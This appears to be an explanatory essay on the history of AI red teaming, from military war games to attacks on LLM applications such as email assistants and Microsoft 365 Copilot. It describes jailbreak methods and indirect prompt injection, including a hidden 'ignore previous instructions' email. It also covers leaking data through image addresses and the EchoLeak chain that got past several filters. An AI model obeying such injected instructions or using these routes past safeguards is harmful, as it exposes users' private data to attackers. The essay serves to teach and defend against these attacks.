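# How AI red teaming has changed as its targets moved from models to applications

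## What was red teaming before language models?

AI red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system, or using it as a careless or vulnerable person might, to find its failures before they do harm. The red team does this work, while the blue team defends the system and repairs what the red team finds. Both names are older than AI products. Armed forces used mock enemies to test their plans, and from the 1970s computer specialists staged similar attacks on operating systems and, later, whole networks. AI red teams took most of their vocabulary from these specialists.

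### From war games to computer networks

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the colours to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. The phrase seems to be much more recent. According to Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, the US military was using it by the 1960s, when a red team modelled Soviet behaviour and a blue team represented the United States.

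Military red teams did more than play the enemy. The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed them in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003). It included devil's advocates, who criticise a plan from inside, and advisory boards, which offer an independent judgement. An organisation sets up each of these groups to challenge its own plans and assumptions. One of the longest-running examples is a US Navy programme that began in the early 1970s and looked for ways the Soviet Union might put American missile submarines at risk. Its staff reasoned from physics and technical feasibility, and paid little attention to what Soviet commanders were culturally inclined to do.

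Another of the Board's cases bears more closely on how much an attacker needs to know, a question that AI red teams now face. In 1992 a task force worried that the US missile defence programme was neglecting relatively unsophisticated countermeasures. The programme responded with a red team deliberately made up of people with no special knowledge of the subject. Typically, half a dozen young officers and civilians received a problem, but no classified information, and had to design a way past American defences. They worked with commercial software and standard machine tools, and several of their devices went on flight tests. This is decent evidence that outsiders can find a weakness without inside knowledge, although the participants had recent engineering degrees and so were not typical members of the public. The Board could not tell whether the results had changed the programme much.

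Red teams could also fail because their own side would not let them attack freely. The US military described Millennium Challenge 2002, a large joint exercise, as an experiment that would allow the opposing force some free play. The opposing force's commander raised concerns afterwards, and the Board concluded that the organisers had orchestrated events in a way that prevented free play. Such an exercise is a demonstration, because the organisers have decided in advance what the red team may find.

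Computers themselves became a target around 1970. *Computer Security and the U.S. Military* (1997) attributes the US military's first systematic investigations to two panels, led by Willis Ware and James Anderson, which reported in 1970 and 1972. An Air Force team then looked for holes in Multics, an operating system shared by many users. Karger and Schell, who wrote that evaluation, looked back on it in *Thirty Years Later* (2002). They had found significant vulnerabilities even though Multics was more secure than other systems of its day. They thought the individual flaws mattered considerably less than the demonstration that malicious software, such as a secret "trap door", could subvert the protection mechanism itself.

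By the 1980s the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, had its own red teams for classified systems, as Majumdar and colleagues recount. The exercise that made the method famous came in 1997. According to Slate's *Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military* (2016), an extract from a book by the journalist Fred Kaplan, the agency's technicians kept detecting intrusions into military networks, but few senior officers took notice. So the NSA's director, Kenneth Minihan, proposed a real attack on those networks instead of a war game on paper.

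In the exercise, Eligible Receiver 97, the NSA red team played hostile forces from North Korea, Iran and Cuba, according to the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University. SC Media's *Book ‘Dark Territory’ chronicles how NSA hacked DoD command-control systems* repeats Kaplan's account that the team used only commercially available equipment and software and broke into the National Military Command Center on the first day. These details rest on one journalist's account, and the Archive notes that very little about the exercise is public. But the official briefing slides, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, confirm that it ran from 9 to 13 June 1997 and exposed significant vulnerabilities in defence information systems. The Archive credits the exercise with leading directly to what became US Cyber Command.

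### A red-team exercise and a penetration test

People often confuse red teaming with penetration testing, which is more common in computer security. For a penetration test, a bank might give testers its online banking site, a list of permitted methods and two weeks to find every exploitable flaw they can. For a red-team exercise, it would give them a goal, such as taking control of the payment system, and let them pursue it as a criminal gang would. They might send a clerk a deceptive email or walk in through an unlocked door. They would ignore any flaw in the banking site that didn't help them reach the payment system.

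The official definitions roughly match this distinction. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes *penetration testing* as testing in which assessors try to defeat a system's security features, "typically working under specific constraints". It describes a *red team exercise* as a simulated attempt, under real-world conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes.

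European financial authorities have written the most detailed rules for the second kind of test. Under the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a red team receives intelligence about the groups most likely to attack a particular institution, then copies their methods against the live systems the institution depends on. Only a small control team inside the institution knows about the test, because it also measures whether the defenders, called the blue team, notice an intrusion and how they respond. Institutions do not pass or fail, and because of the cost each is normally tested about every three years. *TIBER-EU*, a short introduction by the Dutch and German central banks, adds that testers may combine technical flaws with human weaknesses and physical ones, such as open windows and turnstiles that a person can jump.

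A thorough penetration test gives a fairly complete picture of a small area, while a successful red-team exercise shows that one route to the goal exists, but not how many others there are.

In practice, people don't always distinguish red teaming from penetration testing. EU law on the digital resilience of financial firms requires "threat-led penetration tests", and the ECB offers its red-team framework as a way to carry them out. The distinction is even less clear in AI. Feffer and colleagues quote the definition in the 2023 US executive order on AI (since revoked), which describes AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws, often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developers. That is much closer to a penetration test. Majumdar and colleagues similarly complain that many AI companies use red teaming to test something they have already built, although it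 began as a way to question a plan's assumptions early on.

### Attacks on classifiers

The machine-learning systems that first interested security teams were mostly classifiers, which assign each input a label from a fixed list. A spam filter labels mail as wanted or unwanted, a malware detector labels files as safe or malicious, and an image detector labels what a picture shows. Such a system often screens what an attacker sends to a victim, so the attacker has a reason to want a wrong label.

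Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model mislabels it. For example, a simple spam filter might learn a score for each word from past mail, add up the scores in a message and block any message whose total is above 5. The word "winner" scores 3, while "prize" and "claim" score 2 each, so a message with all three words reaches 7 and is blocked. The sender then changes "prize" to "pr1ze", which wasn't in the past mail and so scores 0, and adds a harmless line with the words "meeting" and "agenda", which score −1 each because they are common in ordinary mail. The new total is 3 + 0 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3, so the message goes through, even though a human reader still sees the same offer.

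A sender who could look up the scores would know which words to change. A large neural network has no such list, but an attacker with full access to the network can compute its gradient, which measures how much the output would shift if each part of the input changed slightly. The attacker then adjusts the input in the most useful direction and repeats the calculation. Much academic research on evasion uses methods of this kind. Attackers without such access have to experiment. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes research on attackers who fooled a detector of fraudulent web pages by cropping or stretching a company's logo.

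Data poisoning means tampering with the examples a model learns from, so that it learns something false. A spammer could do this by opening thousands of mail accounts and marking his own advertisements as "not spam". Model theft means copying a model without permission, either by stealing the file that contains it or by sending it many inputs and training an imitation on its answers. A spammer with a stolen copy of a spam filter could privately test messages against it until one got through.

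Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the team grew out of the company's existing red teams and at first looked mainly for traditional security vulnerabilities and for evasion attacks on what they call classical machine-learning models.

### The vocabulary, with an email assistant as the example

A spam filter takes in an email and returns a label. An assistant can take in the same email and answer questions about it in sentences. The assistant's model is the trained network alone, which turns an input into an output. It is a language model, meaning it was trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. If someone pastes in an email and asks for a summary, the model returns one. By itself, it has no mailbox or password and cannot click buttons.

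The application is the product around the model. It includes the window where the user types, the connection to the mailbox, the filters on inputs and outputs, the permissions and a good deal of ordinary software. It also includes the developer's instructions, which accompany every request and might say, for example, that the assistant should only help with email. If the model can choose and carry out actions through tools, such as sending a reply or opening a web page, the application is an agent. The same model can therefore be used in a harmless summariser and in an agent that can delete a year of email.

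The attack surface is all the places where an attacker can put something into a system or get something out of it. The email assistant's inputs include the login page, the box where the user types, and every incoming message and attachment, so anyone who knows the user's address can put text in front of the model. Its outputs include the summaries, any links in them, and any messages the agent sends.

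No team can test all of this against every possible attacker, so it needs a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, what they want, what they can reach, and how much skill and effort they have. One threat model for the assistant might describe a scammer who can email the user, wants them to click a malicious link, and has an afternoon to spend. Another might describe a user who wants the assistant to write something its developer forbids. These two cases call for quite different tests, and a spy who has broken into the developer's servers would call for others.

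A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. For example, the assistant might refuse to draft a threatening letter to a neighbour, but write it when the user presents it as a scene from a film. Direct prompt injection is text typed by the user that overrides the instructions an application gave its model. For example, the user might tell the assistant to forget that it only handles email and to write his school essay. This isn't a jailbreak, because the essay is harmless and the model was never trained to refuse it. Many writers use the two terms loosely, partly because a single message can do both.

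In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in content the model will read. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who call this a cross-prompt injection attack, give an example with such an email assistant. A scammer sends the user an email with hidden text telling the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and output a malicious link. Later, the user asks for a summary of the day's mail. The application passes the scammer's email to the model along with the developer's instructions, and language models often fail to distinguish instructions from the material they are meant to process. The link then appears in the summary, and the user may click on it.

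### Security impacts and safety impacts

A red team classifies the failure by what happens after the click. Bullwinkel and colleagues separate the weakness that makes an attack possible from its impact, the harm that follows, and divide impacts into security and safety. Security impacts include stolen data, stolen passwords and unauthorised actions. The impact falls in this group if the link installs malware or the assistant forwards private messages to a stranger. Safety impacts come from what the system produces, such as hate speech, harmful advice, or material that encourages violence or self-harm. An assistant that helps a user write a cruel message to someone in distress has caused a safety failure, even if there was no security breach.

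The classification depends on the resulting harm, not the technique. In the scammer's case, the assistant only produced text, but the harm is a security matter because the text led to malware or theft. A jailbreak usually has a safety impact, but in an agent with access to files it could have a security impact. Besides attackers, Microsoft's team imitates benign users who run into a failure by accident, such as a distressed person who asks the assistant how to answer a painful email and receives dangerous advice.

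The difference also affects how a team recognises success. A team can often check the system's logs to see whether a private message left the mailbox, but deciding whether a reply to a distressed user was harmful takes judgement, and reasonable people may disagree. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider harms of this sort pervasive but difficult to measure. This problem hardly arose when a system only labelled messages as spam.

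## What changed when language models arrived?

By 2022, companies were offering systems that produced text, computer code or pictures from a written request. Testing one of these systems differed from testing a spam filter in four ways. Attackers could use ordinary language, the same input could lead to different outputs, someone had to decide which outputs counted as failures, and a single model had too many uses to list.

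### Four changes to the work

To fool a classifier, an attacker had to work out which details of an input affected its label, by calculation or by trial and error. A language model accepts plain sentences, so an attacker can attempt a jailbreak just by typing. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* (2023), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, points out that users can do this without access to a model's inner workings. Gradient-based attacks still exist, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic methods often work just as well. As a result, a nurse or a lawyer could join a red team. Attacks also became harder to tell from normal use, since a novelist and an attacker might both ask for a villain's threatening letter.

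A spam filter normally gives the same message the same score every time. A language model builds its reply a fragment at a time and usually picks each fragment partly by chance, so the same request can get a refusal on the first attempt and a harmful answer on the next. Suppose the email assistant gives dangerous advice in 2% of its replies to a certain message. A tester who sends the message once has a 2% chance of seeing the failure, while a tester who makes 100 independent attempts has about an 87% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>). Testers therefore have to estimate how often a failure happens, and a single clean reply after a repair is only weak evidence that the repair worked.

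People often disagree about which text is harmful, so someone has to set a standard for judging it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) defines harmful content as content that violates the company's policies or may harm individuals, groups or society. The report warns that a classifier may pass a love story about a heterosexual couple but mark one with queer characters as unsafe, so the standard itself can be at fault. Similarly, Data & Society's *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023) says that testers are likely to argue over whether an output was fair if they lack a precise and widely accepted definition of fairness. Red teams now needed a written policy and people who could apply it to cases its writers had not foreseen.

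A spam filter has one job, which its developer can describe in a sentence. People use the same language model to plan lessons, write code and ask about chest pain, and no document lists the correct response to everything they might type. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) describes expert red teaming as a search for breadth instead of depth, with the failures it finds serving as "seeds" for more thorough tests. This approach can discover problems that nobody had thought to measure, but it can't establish that the model always responds correctly.

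### DALL-E 2 and the first outside experts

OpenAI carried out preliminary risk assessments for GPT-3, a text generator, and Codex, which writes computer code. It then began using external red teams for major releases in 2022 with DALL-E 2, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). DALL-E 2 makes pictures from written descriptions, so its testers faced much the same problems as testers of language models.

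In February 2022, before the release, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws, as Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) reported. One of their main suggestions was to limit the first release to trusted users. OpenAI did so, at first giving only about 400 people access, for non-commercial use. With GPT-3, by contrast, some companies were already using the model commercially while scholars were still probing it for bias.

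Testers of the DALL-E systems also got past the defences against sexually explicit images by using what Ahmad and colleagues call "visual synonyms". These are descriptions of harmless things that look like the forbidden thing, as ketchup looks like blood. OpenAI strengthened the defences before deployment. A list of banned words would not have been enough, because each word in such a description may be harmless.

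### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic, another AI developer, recruited far more people and asked for no particular expertise. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues paid 324 US crowdworkers to attack a text assistant. Most came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. The researchers asked them to make the assistant say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", but deliberately didn't define "harmful". After each message, the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one, so each message had two chances to produce a bad reply. After the conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

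The crowd produced 38,961 attacks, and the workers considered about 35% of them successful. They did not know which of twelve models they were attacking. These came in three sizes and four types:

- a plain language model;
- a model that received examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation;
- a model that generated 16 replies, from which a separate scoring model kept the two least harmful;
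- a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kind of replies people prefer.

The RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no such trend. This result is uncertain because it comes from the scoring model's ratings, which the RLHF models had been trained to maximise, and size made no clear difference in the attackers' own ratings. The models that chose among 16 replies were hard to attack at every size, although the researchers thought this was partly because they gave evasive answers. The example conversations had reduced toxic replies in earlier tests with fixed questions, but they offered little protection against people who could change their approach as they went.

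Ganguli and colleagues also checked whether people agreed on what counted as a successful attack. Three reviewers re-rated a sample of 1,000 conversations. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attackers was only 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point scale to a yes or no. The 35% success rate therefore depends a good deal on who judges the attacks, and comparing it with a rate from another exercise would be unwise.

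The size of the dataset, almost 39,000 attempts, is a little misleading too. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some reused a template, asking for an insulting word for one group after another, probably because faster work paid better. Others asked how to build a bomb or make methamphetamine, and the researchers did not know whether these workers could tell usable instructions from nonsense. The attacks also left obvious parts of the models' behaviour untested. The researchers saw no attacks that asked for malicious programs, although the models had learned partly from Python code. Their own informal testing found successful attacks that were missing from the crowd's data, such as asking the assistant to play a malevolent character.

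### The experts who tested GPT-4

In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4, eventually bringing in more than 50. Their fields included chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law, education and healthcare. A chemist can judge whether instructions for making a poison would work, but Anthropic could not assume that its crowdworkers could. OpenAI started with a guess about which areas were most dangerous, had the experts test them, and repeated the process as it added safeguards.

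An early version of GPT-4 posed a greater risk of helping people plan attacks and find websites that sold illegal goods. It could also produce hate speech and encourage self-harm. In a preliminary assessment, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, concluded that GPT-4 probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources without human help.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* acknowledges that the experts who tested the model typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that OpenAI's selection favoured risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. The experts worked with early versions and with safeguards still in development, so their findings do not directly describe the model OpenAI released to the public in March 2023. OpenAI also chose the published examples to illustrate particular dangers, so readers cannot tell from them how often the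 model failed.

### A public contest at DEF CON

In August 2023, eight companies submitted language models to a public test at DEF CON 31, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. The White House's account, *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), calls it the first public event of its kind.

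Participants had 50 minutes to attempt 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list them all. Participants could try to make the model reveal a hidden credit card number, get a calculation wrong, invent a US law or explain how to spy on someone. In another task, the model played a company's systems administrator, and participants tried to get it to give them administrator rights. The tasks drew on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which gave the event a rough standard for what counted as a failure.

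Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models. They submitted 6,384 for grading, and the graders accepted 2,702, or about 42% (the slides give 45.39%, which doesn't match those counts). The credit card task attracted the most conversations, 2,350, perhaps because success was easy to recognise. Only 191 dealt with "overcorrection", where participants had to show that a model treated a minority group and the majority inconsistently.

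OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the summary of the later report on the event. The most successful strategies were hard to distinguish from ordinary prompting, such as asking the model to play a role or tell a story. A participant who sounded like an authority could get the model to agree with a false claim. The report concluded that users might do the same by accident, because people naturally tell a chatbot about themselves and their opinions. This is plausible, but the participants were trying to cause failures, so the contest did not measure how often it happens in normal use.

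The contest also did not show which company's model was safest. The data did not label the models by company, and some were research models with little safety training while others had additional filters. Two of the companies, Google and Cohere, also employed some of the report's writers. The 42% acceptance rate is the share of submissions that satisfied the graders, not the share of attacks that worked. Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises, including this one and those on GPT-4 and Anthropic's models, and found that crowds with little time tended to concentrate on failures that were easy to produce. More complicated risks could remain untested.

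The organisers tried a stricter design in 2024. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 people submitted 200 reports of flaws in OLMo, an open language model. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) explains that participants had to show behaviour that significantly violated the model card, which described how the model was supposed to behave. They also had to prove that their input was statistically likely to produce a bad output, so a single bad output was not enough. The model card replaced the missing specification, but it was somewhat artificial because the organisers had deliberately filled it with claims that no model could meet. Even with this standard, a team of judges spent the whole weekend evaluating the reports by hand.

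### Microsoft's return to applications

Bullwinkel and colleagues break down their Microsoft red team's operations from 2021 to 2024 by whether they looked for safety or security failures. In 2021 the team concentrated on application security. Over the following years it increasingly looked for harmful content, but it continued to test for data theft, leaked passwords and attacks that let an outsider run code on a company's machines. Its work therefore didn't follow the steady progression that these exercises could suggest, from security to offensive or dangerous text and only later to applications.

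Applications became more prominent again with Bing Chat, a search assistant that Microsoft released in February 2023. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, begins its account of Bing Chat's red teaming in October 2022, four months before the release. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard Bing Chat as the start of a shift towards applications that connect a language model to databases, tools and outside information. Microsoft's red team now had to consider both what the model might write and what an attacker might do through the software around it. By October 2024, the team had completed more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Microsoft builds many applications, so its mix of work may not be typical of companies that mainly develop models.

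### One term for several kinds of test

By 2023, "red teaming" could refer to a crowdworker typing insults, a chemist checking a recipe or a security specialist breaking into a server. That year's US executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in 2025, did little to narrow the term. Its definition, which Feffer and colleagues quote in full, covers harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations and risks of misuse. Under the definition, dedicated teams using adversarial methods "most often" do the work, so other arrangements would qualify. It doesn't specifically mention theft of the model or attacks on the surrounding software.

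Developers have used definitions at least as broad. In its 2024 response to NIST, OpenAI included "infrastructural threats" in red teaming, as well as harmful outputs and capabilities. It also counted harm from ordinary requests, and said that it sometimes red-teams a new product even when the underlying model is not new. A year earlier, in a footnote to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI had admitted that the term "red team" caused confusion and could give false assurance. It said it was working on clearer language but kept the term for simplicity.

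The Frontier Model Forum says that AI red teaming often examines data, infrastructure and applications as well as a model's outputs. But CSET researchers at DEF CON in 2024 found that attendees mostly used the term for testing a language model with prompts. This usage implicitly put attacks on the model's files and servers in a different category, although many attendees with a security background still associated red teaming with breaking into networks.

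The security firm HiddenLayer divides AI red teaming differently again, into three kinds. The most common is a broad test for weaknesses an attacker could exploit, including prompt injections and jailbreaks. HiddenLayer recommends it for nearly any organisation that relies on AI for critical work. Testers almost always reserve the other two kinds for developers of the most advanced models. In *When 'AI red teaming' becomes security theater*, a practitioner at Giskard, an AI testing firm, defines red teaming more narrowly. He would call running a prepared set of hostile prompts "adversarial evaluation", and compares it to an automatic scan for known software flaws. He thinks the difficult part of red teaming is understanding a particular system and its users well enough to imagine how things could go wrong.

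Defining red teaming broadly has some advantages. A hidden instruction in an email might cause an assistant to leak a password or write something cruel, and two teams could each assume the other had checked for it. The broad definition also gives chemists, linguists and network specialists a reason to work on the same product. Feffer and colleagues accept that red teaming may be valuable as a "big-tent idea", but argue that offering it as an answer to every risk verges on security theatre.

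The lack of a common definition of red teaming mainly hurts people who have to rely on the results. CSET warned in 2023 that without one, a rule requiring companies to red-team their systems would be wide open to interpretation, and that a red-teamed model is not necessarily both safe and secure. The maker of an email assistant could truthfully claim to have red-teamed it after typing a thousand offensive requests into the model, without ever sending the assistant an email with hidden instructions.

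## Why is testing the model alone not enough?

Someone who tests only a model sends it a request and judges whether the reply is acceptable. In the email assistant, the same model works alongside a mailbox, filters, a display and an account with access to private files. Any of these can fail while the model does what its developer intended. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that attackers look for the weakest part of a product, whether or not it is AI. It adds that a system can be vulnerable even if each part is safe on its own, and that a secure system can contain insecure parts if the right controls surround them. Testing only the model can therefore make a product look safer or more dangerous than it is.

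### The parts of an email assistant

Jailbreaks and direct prompt injections enter through the user's input, and testing the model alone reveals many of them, provided that testers try every kind of input the product accepts. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that accepts both images and text. It usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the instructions appeared as text in an image, so typed tests alone would have missed the problem.

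To answer the request, the application retrieves the user's emails, and perhaps related documents, and passes them to the model. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. A tester can paste a hostile email into a model and measure how often the model obeys it. But that doesn't show whether a stranger's email would reach the model in the real product, or whether the search might return a file the user has no right to read. NVIDIA's AI red team, which has assessed dozens of applications, often finds both problems. Sometimes the application's copy of the data doesn't preserve the original permissions, or updates them too late. In other cases, too many people can add material to the data it searches. This is hard to fix in an email assistant, which has to read mail from strangers to be useful.

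The application also adds the developer's system instructions, which may tell the model to ignore any commands inside an email. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) describes a stronger version called Spotlighting. The application marks the outside text, for example by putting a special character between words, and the instructions tell the model not to obey marked text. Microsoft calls this a probabilistic defence because it makes an attack less likely to succeed but can't rule it out, whereas a deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack will fail. Testers who leave out the product's instructions, or write their own, may get a different failure rate from the one its users face.

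The model then writes the summary, which is the step a model-only test examines directly. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following instructions, which makes a model more useful but may also make it easier to jailbreak.

A product may have filters that check the text before it reaches the model, the reply afterwards, or both. A model-only test leaves these filters out, so it can overstate or understate the product's risk. A jailbreak that works on the model may fail in the product because a filter blocks the reply. The developer may also be relying on a filter that an attacker can easily get past, which a model-only test would not reveal.

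Next, the user's browser displays the reply. The model produces only text, but the browser may turn part of that text into a link or an image. If the image is on an attacker's server, the browser contacts that server to fetch it without the user clicking anything, and the image's address can carry private data from the mailbox. NVIDIA's team notes that a researcher, Johann Rehberger, publicised this problem in 2023, and the team still finds it. In a model-only test, the same reply would look like harmless text, and someone grading replies for offensive content would probably accept it.

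The assistant may also connect to other services, such as a calendar, a search engine or a program that runs code. One of the most serious problems NVIDIA's team keeps finding is an application that runs code written by its model without isolating it from the rest of the system. An attacker who controls the model's output can then control the application. The network connection can also leak information. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite an attack that reconstructed encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot from the lengths of their fragments. The attack didn't exploit any weakness in the model, and the only remedy was a safer way of sending the data.

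The last part is the user's account and its permissions, which determine what the assistant can read and do. In January 2026, customers reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat was using emails with confidential labels in its answers, despite a policy that should have prevented this. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes a notice in which Microsoft attributed the problem to a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) reports that a fix followed in February. The failure did not require an attacker or any misbehaviour by the model, which was only summarising the text it received. Microsoft had recommended these labels and policies in 2025 to control what Copilot could use, but even a deterministic defence like this can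 fail because of a bug in ordinary code.

### One model, two products

In a hypothetical example, two companies build email assistants on the same model. A tester sends each product 10,000 hostile emails with hidden instructions to find private information in the mailbox and send it to an outsider. In each product, the model follows the instructions in 2% of the emails, or 200.

Product A shows its summaries as plain text, loads nothing from the web and has no tools for sending messages. Product B is identical except that it automatically loads images from outside links.

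| Illustrative result | Product A | Product B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hostile emails read | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Hidden instructions obeyed | 200 | 200 |
| Automatic leaks of private data | 0 | up to 200 |

The attack success rate is 2% for both products if success means the model obeyed, but 0% for Product A and up to 2% for Product B if it means private data reached the attacker. A model-only test can measure only how often the model obeys, while the companies' customers are likely to care more about how often private data reaches an attacker.

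The 200 obeyed instructions in Product A could still do harm. An email could make the assistant add a false phone number for the user's bank to the summary, and the user might call it. But an instruction that only changes the tone of a summary is a nuisance. Microsoft similarly treats a prompt injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact.

The makers of Product B could improve the model until it obeyed only 1% of the instructions, but up to 100 emails would still leak data. Stopping the product from loading outside images would eliminate all the automatic leaks without changing the model, although the makers would still have to deal with links that users might click. A filter that removed 90% of the hostile emails would leave 1,000, of which the model would obey 20 at its current rate. That figure is optimistic, because a real attacker could keep rewriting the email until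 it passed the filter, and the emails that got through might be better at manipulating the model.

According to the software developer Simon Willison (2025), data theft becomes possible when a system combines access to private data, exposure to hostile content and a way to send data out. Product A has the first two but not the third, so it would send nothing out even if the model obeyed all 10,000 emails. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output, including any private information in its context. A red team can therefore start by assuming the model has failed, then check what the rest of the application allows.

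### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security found a way around Microsoft 365 Copilot's safeguards and named it EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives their account.

The attack began with a single email to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal files. Hidden instructions in the email made the model put sensitive information into the address of an image, and the browser sent the information out when it tried to load the image.

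Several safeguards failed. A classifier that screened for prompt injections let the email through because the instructions seemed meant for the employee. Another safeguard removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed some ways of writing them. The browser would load images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service could fetch outside addresses on the attacker's behalf.

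Testing only the model could have shown that it sometimes followed instructions in an email. But even a very thorough test of GPT-4, the OpenAI model that Copilot used, could not have uncovered the gap in the link filter or the problem with the approved service, because those flaws were in Microsoft's product. Someone checking only the list of approved sites might have missed the danger too, since the attack depended on a model that would write the address.

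The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025). Reddy and Gujral (2025), in the case study *EchoLeak*, report that Microsoft fixed it in May 2025 and that it was publicly disclosed on 11 June. There was no evidence that anyone had used the flaw maliciously, so EchoLeak shows what an attacker could have done, but not actual harm to customers.

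Aim had a commercial interest in the story because it also developed protection against this type of attack. Reddy and Gujral rely heavily on Aim's description, so their study is not really independent confirmation, but Microsoft's advisory confirms that an unauthorised attacker could obtain information over a network. Willison calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks that people had already found in a dozen products, so the claim that it was the first of its kind needs qualification. According to Ravia, its main novelty was that the victim didn't have to click a link or direct Copilot to the hostile email.

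### Microsoft's tests of more than 100 products

About three-quarters of the products that Microsoft's red team had tested by October 2024 were something other than a model on its own. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* gives the breakdown as 45% apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins (which add functions to another product) and 15% copilots (assistants, such as one for email). These figures don't show which kind of product had the most serious flaws.

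To compare such different cases, Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each one in five parts: the system under test, the actor the team imitates, the actor's methods, the weakness and the impact.

The team advises starting with the impact and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. For an email assistant, testers might choose the theft of a confidential contract as the impact, then look for every way its text could leave the company. This approach is more useful than starting from a list of popular jailbreaks, many of which may have nothing to do with the contract.

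One of the team's cases involved an application that used generative AI to process videos. It ran an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video program. A hostile user looked for the services behind the application and uploaded a specially made video file that exploited a flaw in FFmpeg. The flaw, called server-side request forgery, let the user make the company's server send requests on his behalf. This could have given him access to internal resources and greater privileges in the system. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. The attack did not require the AI model to make a mistake, so testing the model alone could not have found the problem.

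In another operation, testers combined several weaknesses. They first used prompts in a language with little training data to learn about the application's internal functions. They then used an indirect prompt injection to get the model to write a script that called those functions. When the script ran, it extracted private user data. Separate teams that each saw only one step might have rated the disclosed function names and the script as minor, because the serious result appeared only when the steps were combined.

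Many published exercises don't go this far. Sinha and colleagues draw on an earlier review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about traditional cyber red teams. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, but none reported scanning for or exploiting ordinary software flaws. None of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. Published papers are an imperfect guide to practice, since companies keep many exercises private and Microsoft's team tests for both kinds of flaw. But the review suggests that each community often tests only its own part of an application.

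### Testing over a product's lifetime

Some flaws come from decisions a company made long before it had a product to test. Product B's leaks, for example, began with its designers' decision to load outside images. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teams concentrate on models and pay too little attention to such decisions and to the people and organisations around a product. They propose testing both the model, which they call micro-level red teaming, and the whole system from its first idea to its retirement, which they call macro-level red teaming.

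System-level red teaming can cover seven stages of a system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the red team at a company planning an email assistant would ask whether the assistant needs AI at all, who might misuse it and what it must never do. The company might decide that it must never send a message without approval. During design, the team would study how the system's parts could interact badly and whether users might trust the assistant's summaries too much. It would then check the data for missing groups or tampering, and the development process for unsafe outside code.

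The later stages cover failures that a test before release can miss. At deployment, the team would check how the assistant handled heavy use or a failed update. During maintenance, it would check whether performance was slowly declining and whether staff had begun to ignore frequent alarms. When the company retired the assistant, the team would look for private emails left in old backups.

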